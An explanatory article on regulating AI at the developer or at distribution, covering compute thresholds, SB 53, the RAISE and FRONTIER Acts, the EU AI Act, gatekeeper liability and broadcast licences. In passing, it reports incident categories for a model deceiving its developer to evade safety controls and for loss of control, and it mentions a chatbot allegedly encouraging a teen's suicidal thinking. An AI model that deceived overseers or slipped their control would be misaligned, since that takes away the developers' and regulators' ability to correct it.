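# Regulating AI at Distribution or at the Developer

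## The AI supply chain and the two places to regulate it

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of law that governs how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which one organisation trains at great expense and many others distribute to the public. To prevent harm from such a model, a government can place duties on the developer, the organisation that trains it. It can also place duties on distributors, which bring an AI product, a model or its output to the public without having made it. Distributors include app stores, broadcasters, telephone carriers, online platforms and websites that host models for download.

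Lawmakers regulate AI both at distribution and at the developer, and the difference often goes unremarked. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. News reports call all of these "AI legislation", although one may concern bias in hiring software and another the use of a model to build a weapon. Such laws bind different companies, which differ in what they can see of a harm and what they can do to stop it.

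### From the training run to the phone

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the actors in the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, "complementary and enabling platforms", and end users. A companion chatbot on a twelve-year-old's phone shows how the stages connect.

A chatbot's supply chain starts with hardware. Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading chip factories use. Most developers rent the chips from a cloud provider, usually Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Because cloud providers charge by usage, they already measure how much computation each customer uses, and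 they can cut a customer off immediately. Neither the chip maker nor the cloud provider needs to know what the finished model will be used for.

Data suppliers, such as web scrapers and labelling companies, provide the text and human judgements that the developer uses to train the model. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, can train it to refuse certain requests or avoid certain subjects. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model into a product or uses it in its own work, then gives the chatbot a name, a personality and an age limit. The deployer is usually the first company in the chain that can see how a particular child uses the product.

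Developer and deployer are often the same company, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Curl and Rozenshtein describe two lawsuits over harm at this point in the chain. A mother sued the companion service Character.AI over her son's suicide, alleging defects in the product's design. The parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI had both trained the model and run the product, so the parents did not have to choose whether to blame the developer or the deployer.

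Next, the app store lists the chatbot, attaches an age rating and delivers the download. Curl and Rozenshtein give no separate stage to app stores or to model hosts, the websites such as Hugging Face from which people download models. Both fit best in the sixth stage, though not perfectly. The primer's examples for that stage are Amazon, the odd-job service TaskRabbit and the social network company Meta, through which a user might buy a precursor chemical, hire a courier or spread disinformation after a chatbot has helped with the plan. Users act on a chatbot's help through those platforms, whereas an app store or a model host distributes the AI product itself and can therefore keep it from the user before any conversation takes place.

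The child can bypass the store by opening the same chatbot in a web browser. If the underlying model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, a stranger can also get a copy from a model host, weaken its safeguards and offer it under another name.

The user is at the end of the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein argue for holding users responsible when their own choices cause the harm. They give the example of a lawyer, who must check the citations a language model produces. That reasoning applies far better to a professional than to a twelve-year-old, who is both the user and the person harmed.

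One company can have many roles in the AI supply chain. Google helps design AI chips, rents out computing power through Google Cloud, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind, deploys them in Gemini and runs an app store. A law addressed to "Google" or to "AI companies" would not make clear which of these activities it covers, so Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to regulate by role, whichever company performs it.

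### Whom a rule binds and what triggers it

A developer rule is a legal duty on the organisation that trains the model. A distribution rule is a legal duty on a distributor, or one that someone must meet before a product can reach the public. A law's category depends on whom it binds and what triggers the duty.

Two measures on chatbots that offer emotional support show why it matters where regulation applies. A Tennessee bill, new when Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, would make it a felony to train a language model to "provide emotional support" through open-ended conversation. The crime would be complete before anyone had talked to the model. Illinois instead banned AI therapy chatbots, so the offence there is using the system for therapy.

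Some rules are hybrids of the two categories. For example, a law that requires developers to test a model before releasing it binds the developer, but the duty applies only when the developer wants to release the model.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee proposal on emotional support | Whoever trains the model | Training for that purpose | Developer rule |
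| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | Large frontier developers, who train models at or near the highest capability available | Falling within the law's definition; an incident | Developer rule |
| Mandatory testing before release | The developer | The decision to release | Hybrid |
| Federal Take It Down Act: remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes | Online platforms | A notification | Distribution rule |

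A rule's trigger determines which conduct it misses. While a developer uses a model only inside its own organisation, known as internal deployment, a hybrid rule does not apply. If the danger lies in what the company's own staff or software agents do with an unreleased model, a rule triggered by release applies too late or not at all. Release is easy to observe, however. Curl and Rozenshtein count submission for review before deployment among the duties that regulators can easily verify, and contrast it with a company's internal safety practices, for which regulators depend on whistleblowers, audits or investigations.

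Duties on deployers fall between developer rules and distribution rules. A duty that the deployer must meet before releasing a product works as a distribution rule, even though the deployer made the product. A duty to report malfunctions after launch is neither kind of rule, and it depends on the deployer's knowledge of how people use the product.

### What a licence adds

Most legal duties let a company act first, and a regulator or an injured person takes it to court if it breaks a rule. To get damages, an injured person must also show a loss and connect it to the defendant. This is hard when a developer, a deployer and a user all contributed, and even harder when the injury is psychological and has several possible causes.

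A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, so an applicant must satisfy an authority before starting. The authority can attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it if the holder breaks them.

Doctors, for example, need a licence to practise, and Darrow (2014) notes in *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers* that keeping it can depend on continuing education. Many US states also require doctors to consult a prescription database before they prescribe opioids and similar drugs. Dave, Erten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* that a doctor who skips the check risks discipline from the state licensing board. The missed check is itself the breach, so nobody has to prove that a patient overdosed or estimate the loss.

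Withdrawing a licence also differs in kind from imposing a fine. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own safety framework. A rich company can treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business, but not the loss of its right to operate. However, Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and a regulator may hesitate to shut down a company on which millions of customers rely. If companies expect to keep their licences after any breach, the threat of withdrawal does little to deter them.

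Lawmakers can require a licence at any point in the chain, whether for broadcasting, releasing a model, or training one. Some researchers propose licences for training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, much as governments license aerospace and nuclear activities. Under these proposals, cloud providers would refuse to host a run that lacked government approval. Such a regime requires officials to foresee harms, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and it needs an agency with the staff to judge applications. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a government with broad authority to cut off computing access could use it against firms that the ruling party dislikes, and any licence that officials can refuse or revoke at their discretion carries the same risk.

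### When to enlist a gatekeeper

In the training-licence proposal the cloud provider would do part of the state's enforcement work. Many distribution rules have the same structure: they require one company to obstruct a wrong that somebody else commits. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the standard account of when this is justified. A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent a wrong by refusing its service to the wrongdoer, and Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could have withheld their cooperation in this way and did not. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the classic examples. Kraakman treated this liability as a supplement to punishing the wrongdoer, and set four conditions for it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In substance they are:

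1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Private incentives for gatekeepers to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper that must suspect everyone will obstruct honest customers.

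A pharmacist who receives an opioid prescription is a good test case. Under the section of the US Code of Federal Regulations titled *Purpose of issue of prescription*, the doctor has the main responsibility for proper prescribing, but the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces the same penalties as the person who issued it.

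The first condition is easy to meet. Opioid overdoses have killed more than 700,000 people in the United States since 1999, and criminal penalties for drug dealing have not stopped the supply. Part of that supply comes from "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors for personal use or resale.

On the second condition, a pharmacy earns money by filling prescriptions and none by refusing them. The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M* (2025) describes allegations that the pharmacy chain knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions between 2012 and 2023, pressed its pharmacists to work quickly, and stopped them from warning one another about suspect prescribers. Walgreens settled for $300 million, with another $50 million due if it changed hands before fiscal year 2032. No court ruled on the allegations, but they are consistent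 with the incentive to fill prescriptions. US courts and legislatures took the opposite view of incentives for online platforms. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) reports that they supposed market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors without any threat of liability.

The fourth condition is detection, which depends partly on whether anyone looks. The warning signs in the Walgreens complaint were visible at the counter. They included excessive quantities, refills far too early, and a combination of three drugs that is notorious for abuse. Doctor shopping is harder to spot, because each pharmacist and each doctor may see only one ordinary prescription. State databases that record a patient's prescriptions across providers solve that problem if somebody consults them. The studies that Dave and colleagues review found that voluntary databases changed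 little or nothing, while laws that compel prescribers to check the record reduced opioid misuse. Even under these laws, doctors in the early-adopting states took three to four years or longer to reach full use, because access was awkward and the systems did not fit their routines.

The third condition holds only in part. Other research that Dave and colleagues cite found that mandatory checks cut deaths from prescription opioids, but deaths from heroin rose as some users moved to that more dangerous drug, whose supply no pharmacist or doctor controls. Dave and colleagues compared police reports from 31 states between 2006 and 2019, before and after states adopted the mandates. They found about 9 percent fewer reports by women of violence from intimate partners, partly offset by a small rise in incidents involving suspected heroin users. Applying the test to an AI distributor therefore requires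 finding out where refused users or developers would go instead.

As with pharmacists, a gatekeeper's job can be more or less demanding. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test, and chaperones, who monitor a client over a long relationship. A cloud provider that reports a foreign customer's large training run acts as a whistleblower. An app store that blocks a child's account from an adult-rated chatbot acts as a bouncer, though an unusual one, because the person it turns away is the potential victim. Darrow identifies the same pattern in doctors who decline to prescribe a poor medicine. If a law instead required the store to judge whether a chatbot's conversations were harming its users, the store would become a chaperone. Detection would then be far more expensive, and the store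 would know much less than the deployer does.

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that Kraakman's approach treats the people whose access gatekeepers control only as possible wrongdoers and neglects their rights, including freedom of expression and privacy. The objection is stronger for information than for opioids. A pharmacist who refuses a valid prescription harms a patient who can try another pharmacy, whereas a dominant app store that rejects a lawful chatbot, or demands proof of age from every adult, decides for most of the market at once. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, finds the same problem wherever regulators require large firms to inspect and punish their business partners. The arrangement helps agencies that lack resources, but a badly designed one gives the firm broad authority without accountability.

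## Rules on the developer: compute and revenue thresholds

A developer knows its own model far better than a gatekeeper, which has to judge a danger somebody else created. The difficulty with regulating developers is choosing which ones to cover. Thousands of organisations train AI models, and most of those models could not help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Lawmakers therefore want a test that identifies the developers of the most capable, or frontier, models. A company must also be able to apply the test before it knows what its model can do.

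Most lawmakers have settled on training compute to decide which models or developers a rule covers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the rule applies above a set amount, called a compute threshold. Several laws add a test of the company's revenue or spending.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the computer runs a forward pass, which predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. For a standard language model this gives:

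training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes an estimated 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ that US states use. The developer would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not to California's law.

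The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

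This estimate covers only pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, pretraining took roughly 99 percent of total compute when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds. By mid-2025, the paper adds, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. If the later stages made up 20 percent of the total for the example model, the total would be 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would have to use more than four times as much compute on later training as on pretraining.

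The main laws all count training done after the original run. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, adds the compute from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification the developer later applies. California's SB 53 has almost the same wording, and New York has adopted California's definition of a covered model. The EU counts all compute intended to improve the model before deployment, expressly including compute used to generate synthetic training data.

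The American wording does not specify how to treat synthetic data, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list other gaps. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A model that keeps learning after release might accumulate compute indefinitely. Two states with identical thresholds could resolve these points differently, so that only one covers a given model. A company near a threshold would have a reason to choose the accounting method that keeps it below.

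### What covered developers owe

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as the main sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, depending on the harm.

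These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that takes in $30 billion a year, the maximum is $900 million. The duties don't depend on revenue, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same duties as Google.

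California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, distinguishes developers by size. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on each model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must publish and follow a safety framework. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

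The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed covered models that had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP and had also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought its obligations were too broad and vague, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's.

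Some differences between the New York and California laws remained. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident with California's 15 days. New York also created an office with power to write further rules inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the department's costs. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the developer does not need approval. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that registration had opened by November, before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

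Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and address a weakness of the California model, under which a company writes its own framework and the state has few ways to check whether the company follows it.

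The federal FRONTIER Act would extend audits nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November, Trahan announced a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The provisions described here are from the July bill.

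That bill has three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, must also publish a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must hire an independent verification organisation, an assessor that the department licenses. The assessor can see unredacted records and must report at least every six months.

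The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether that framework is good enough. The bill's standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the developer, which has a strong incentive to release the model, would still weigh the two itself before release. The companies would also pay their assessors, but the bill forbids developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result and requires an annual government report on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry.

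| Law | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
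| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (July bill) | 10²⁶ | Tiers by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting, audit and verification duties; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to restrict a model |

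At the federal bill's lower penalty rate, a developer that published its framework 100 days late could owe $100 million, which would matter even to a rich company.

### Few companies, bound before release

Compute and revenue thresholds together cover very few companies. Brookings's *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A state office with a handful of specialists can read that many safety frameworks, but it could not read one from every business that uses a chatbot.

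There are more models than firms above the thresholds. The research organisation Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶ by then, though Epoch estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶.

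A developer can also tell before training starts whether a law will cover it, because it has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens and can use the formula to calculate the training compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the statute covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A distributor cannot learn of a danger at that stage because there is no model to distribute yet.

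Early coverage affects incident reports. The federal bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four require no harm. A company that discovered thieves had copied an unreleased model would have 72 hours to report it.

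Revenue tests weaken this advantage. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The federal bill's test of $50 million over three years is much easier to meet, but a company that sold nothing would still fall outside the large tier. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford compliance but a poor measure of danger, particularly for companies that postpone selling products to concentrate on research.

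### How well compute tracks danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, chose 10²⁶ FLOP as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No one has found that models become dangerous at that level. The law often relies on rough substitutes, such as speed limits, so that alone is no objection. Compute thresholds become a problem when training compute is a poor guide to capability, as has happened in several ways.

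In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. Models of this kind perform better on many tasks when they have more computing time to answer, which training thresholds do not count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ training threshold. A few months later, o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

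Developers can also pass on capability with little compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and the reasoning that a Google model produced in answering them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. That is at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, if the chips ran at peak speed throughout, or one four-millionth of the American threshold. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Inserting the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop made it think longer and raised its score on one such contest from 50 to 57 percent.

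The result does not prove that distillation transfers every ability. Competition mathematics is a narrow test, and the experiment started from a capable model that another company had trained at great expense. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy. A threshold can therefore still catch the first model with a dangerous ability, while missing the cheaper models that acquire it later. How much that matters depends on the harm. Later copies of a chatbot that manipulates children are as harmful as the original, but even a few months' warning of a new kind of cyberattack would give defenders time to repair their systems.

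The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls without any copying. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls by a factor of ten in about 27 months. A level of performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach at the start of 2025, the American threshold, would take only 10²⁵, the European threshold, by the spring of 2027. The estimate comes from pretraining progress on standard language tests, so it may not hold exactly for dangerous skills, but it is hard to dispute that the requirement is falling.

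DeepSeek shows how these problems combine when the developer is foreign. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model trained from DeepSeek-V3, and reported that it performed comparably to o1 in mathematics and coding. It later put the cost of the additional training at $294,000. Training V3 had taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the additional training added too little for the total to reach either threshold. California's law did not cover R1. Because DeepSeek published the parameters for anyone to download, the EU's ordinary duties for a model of that size amounted to little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

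A lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek on paper, but it would have been harder to enforce, because fines work on companies with staff, assets or customers within the regulator's reach. A developer in Hangzhou that gives its model away has much less to lose by defying California than OpenAI does, especially once copies are on other people's computers.

A fixed threshold can also become too low. As chips improve and companies buy more of them, ordinary models exceed it, and regulators have to spread their attention over models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with a relative one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The relative threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, but a company could fall under the rule, or out of it, because of a competitor's training run.

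The laws differ in how easily they can adapt to these changes. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a state department recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds every two years and take account of gains in efficiency, but it could raise them and not lower them. The bill would therefore let the department correct a threshold that covers too many models, but not extend the rules to an efficient model that is dangerous at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

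Supporters of thresholds have a reasonable answer to much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) treat compute as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions it needs. On that view, when a harmless model occasionally exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to file one report. The more serious problem is that the filter misses models that need examination but fall below the threshold.

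### The case for regulating use

Some critics would drop developer rules altogether. Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). The firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on them. That is a reason to examine his premises carefully, but it does not make them false.

Perault begins with historical examples. No single law governs how engineers build computers, but people who commit crimes with them are liable. Congress helped the internet grow without placing duties on its underlying protocols. People who hurt others with hammers are liable, though no separate law governs making hammers. These examples are accurate but selective, since governments also require approval for new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors before anyone is hurt. They do so where a single failure can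 kill many people and the user cannot judge the product. The main disagreement is whether frontier models are more like hammers or reactors, and historical examples cannot settle it. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concern models that, unlike hammers, supply the missing knowledge for a weapon or act without human oversight.

Perault also argues that compliance costs protect large companies from competition, because they fall hardest on small companies, which cannot hire dozens of lawyers. This is a serious objection to a rule covering every model, but a much weaker one to laws whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A start-up that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would owe a transparency report in California, but a company that can pay for such a run can usually pay for a report. The objection is stronger against the EU's rules, because their compute threshold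 is ten times lower and they have no revenue test.

Another premise is that developer rules do not directly protect consumers, because the law already prohibits fraud, discrimination and other harmful conduct whether or not the offender uses AI. Perault would instead fund training for prosecutors and coordination between agencies. This is persuasive for fraud. A rule about training runs would not help a pensioner tricked by a cloned voice, and the criminal would probably have used a small model anyway. The argument is much less persuasive for a harm that kills hundreds of people. Punishment afterwards cannot restore the victims, the person responsible may be dead or abroad, and no individual could pay the damages. The argument also does not clearly apply to a model that deceives its own user. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that such a fault arises during training and that users can rarely detect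 it, so a rule for users would put the duty on the people in danger.

John deVadoss, who made a similar case for regulating use in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, named app stores and cloud providers as the points where a government can enforce its rules. His version of regulating use therefore includes rules on distribution, such as a law that makes an app store refuse certain products, as well as rules that bind the user, such as a law that punishes a fraudster. Under a distribution rule, the store becomes a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, and the rule's success depends on whether people can get the model elsewhere. A commercial chatbot with millions of users is easy to control at an app store, but a model on somebody's own computer or one that a developer has not yet released does not pass through a store.

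Use rules can also be more burdensome than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that materially affected a person's access to jobs, credit, health care and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. HB 1709 was unusually broad, however. Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots is also a use rule, but it covers a single activity.

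### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third option, which is to regulate large AI developers as companies, so that the duties depend on what an organisation does and not on the size of any particular model. Their sample statute would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would accept a test based on compute spending or on a combination of measures.

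Their model is financial regulation. Regulators examine drugs product by product, because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so American regulators supervise the bank itself. They argue that an AI developer is more like a bank, because it updates its models constantly and one security failure or misaligned internal system could affect everything it builds.

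Several of their cases involve no model above a threshold, so a rule about the properties of individual models would miss them. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, although each was cheap to train.

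They also reject using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation. Researchers still disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would also have a reason not to look. A spending test creates no such incentive. Spending also changes slowly, and officials without technical training can follow it more easily than changes in how models learn.

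The proposal's comparison with banks tends to hide its weaknesses. A regulator can inspect a bank's accounts under long-established rules, but the sample definition of covered research depends on whether a company aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute for years. A high spending threshold also exempts developers who imitate existing models cheaply. The researchers who built s1 spent almost nothing, and a developer that distilled a frontier model for a few million dollars would remain far below $1 billion. Foreign companies may not publish their spending.

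The FRONTIER Act already follows much of this approach. Its duties cover security, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, and its upper tiers depend on spending. But a company enters those tiers only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that spent $5 billion a year on many models, each just under that threshold, would have no duties under the Act. Congress could cover that company by removing the compute condition from the upper tiers. A company that cheaply imitated others' models would still fall outside the law, because both its compute and its spending would be too low.

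## Broadcast and telephone licences

If a television channel shows a faked video of a politician, the regulator can act against the channel regardless of how much compute was used to train the model that made the video. Broadcast licences therefore cover the output of models that fall below compute thresholds, but only when a licensed company carries that output to the public.

### How a television licence works

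Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, publishes the standard licence that it gives to cable and satellite channels. The *Television Licensable Content Service Licence* is a 33-page form with blanks for the company's name and a description of its channel. To get one, a company applies and makes a declaration about its affairs. The licence lasts until the company surrenders it or Ofcom revokes it, and the company needs Ofcom's consent to transfer it.

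The most important condition requires the channel to follow Ofcom's code of programme standards, including any later revision, so Ofcom can change what every channel must do without reissuing licences. The advertising conditions let Ofcom order a channel to drop a particular advertisement or a whole class of them, and require the channel to check certain types of advertisement before showing them. The channel must also employ enough people who know the rules.

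Other conditions make breaches easy to find. The channel must record everything it broadcasts, keep the recordings for 60 days and give them to Ofcom on request. It must also have a complaints procedure and keep a record of complaints for at least a year. If a viewer complains that a news clip was fake, Ofcom can watch what the viewer saw. Ofcom may soon find more breaches that nobody reported, because its AI strategy for 2026/27 includes a planned pilot that would use language models to analyse news content (Ofcom, 2026).

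If Ofcom finds a breach, it has three main sanctions, and it must let the channel respond before using any of them:

1. It can make the channel broadcast a correction or a statement of Ofcom's findings.
2. It can fine the channel up to £250,000 or 5 percent of its revenue from advertising, subscriptions and sponsorship, whichever is greater. The maximum is £250,000 for a channel that takes in £2 million a year and £5 million for one that takes in £100 million.
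3. It can revoke the licence. Ofcom first sends a notice that identifies the breach and sets a deadline for putting it right. If the channel misses the deadline, Ofcom can revoke the licence when it considers this necessary in the public interest.

The notice with a deadline works as a final warning. If a programme is likely to incite crime or disorder, Ofcom can instead issue a notice that suspends the licence immediately, and the channel has 21 days to argue its case while off the air. Ofcom can also revoke a licence without any offending programme, for example if the company lied in its application or if Ofcom no longer considers it "fit and proper" to hold a licence.

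### Reaching companies that hold no licence

A regulator can also use a licence to control companies that do not hold one. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has licensed radio stations since 1934 but did not license the national networks that supplied many of their programmes. By the end of 1938 the networks had contracts with 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations. Many of these contracts barred a station from carrying any other network's programmes and gave the network first claim on much of the station's airtime.

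In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse a licence to any station with a contract of this kind. The rule placed no duty on the networks, but they had to rewrite their contracts or lose their stations. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC) sued, and in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to two. The FCC had also objected to one company running two networks, as NBC did. NBC sold one of them in 1943, and the buyer renamed it the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

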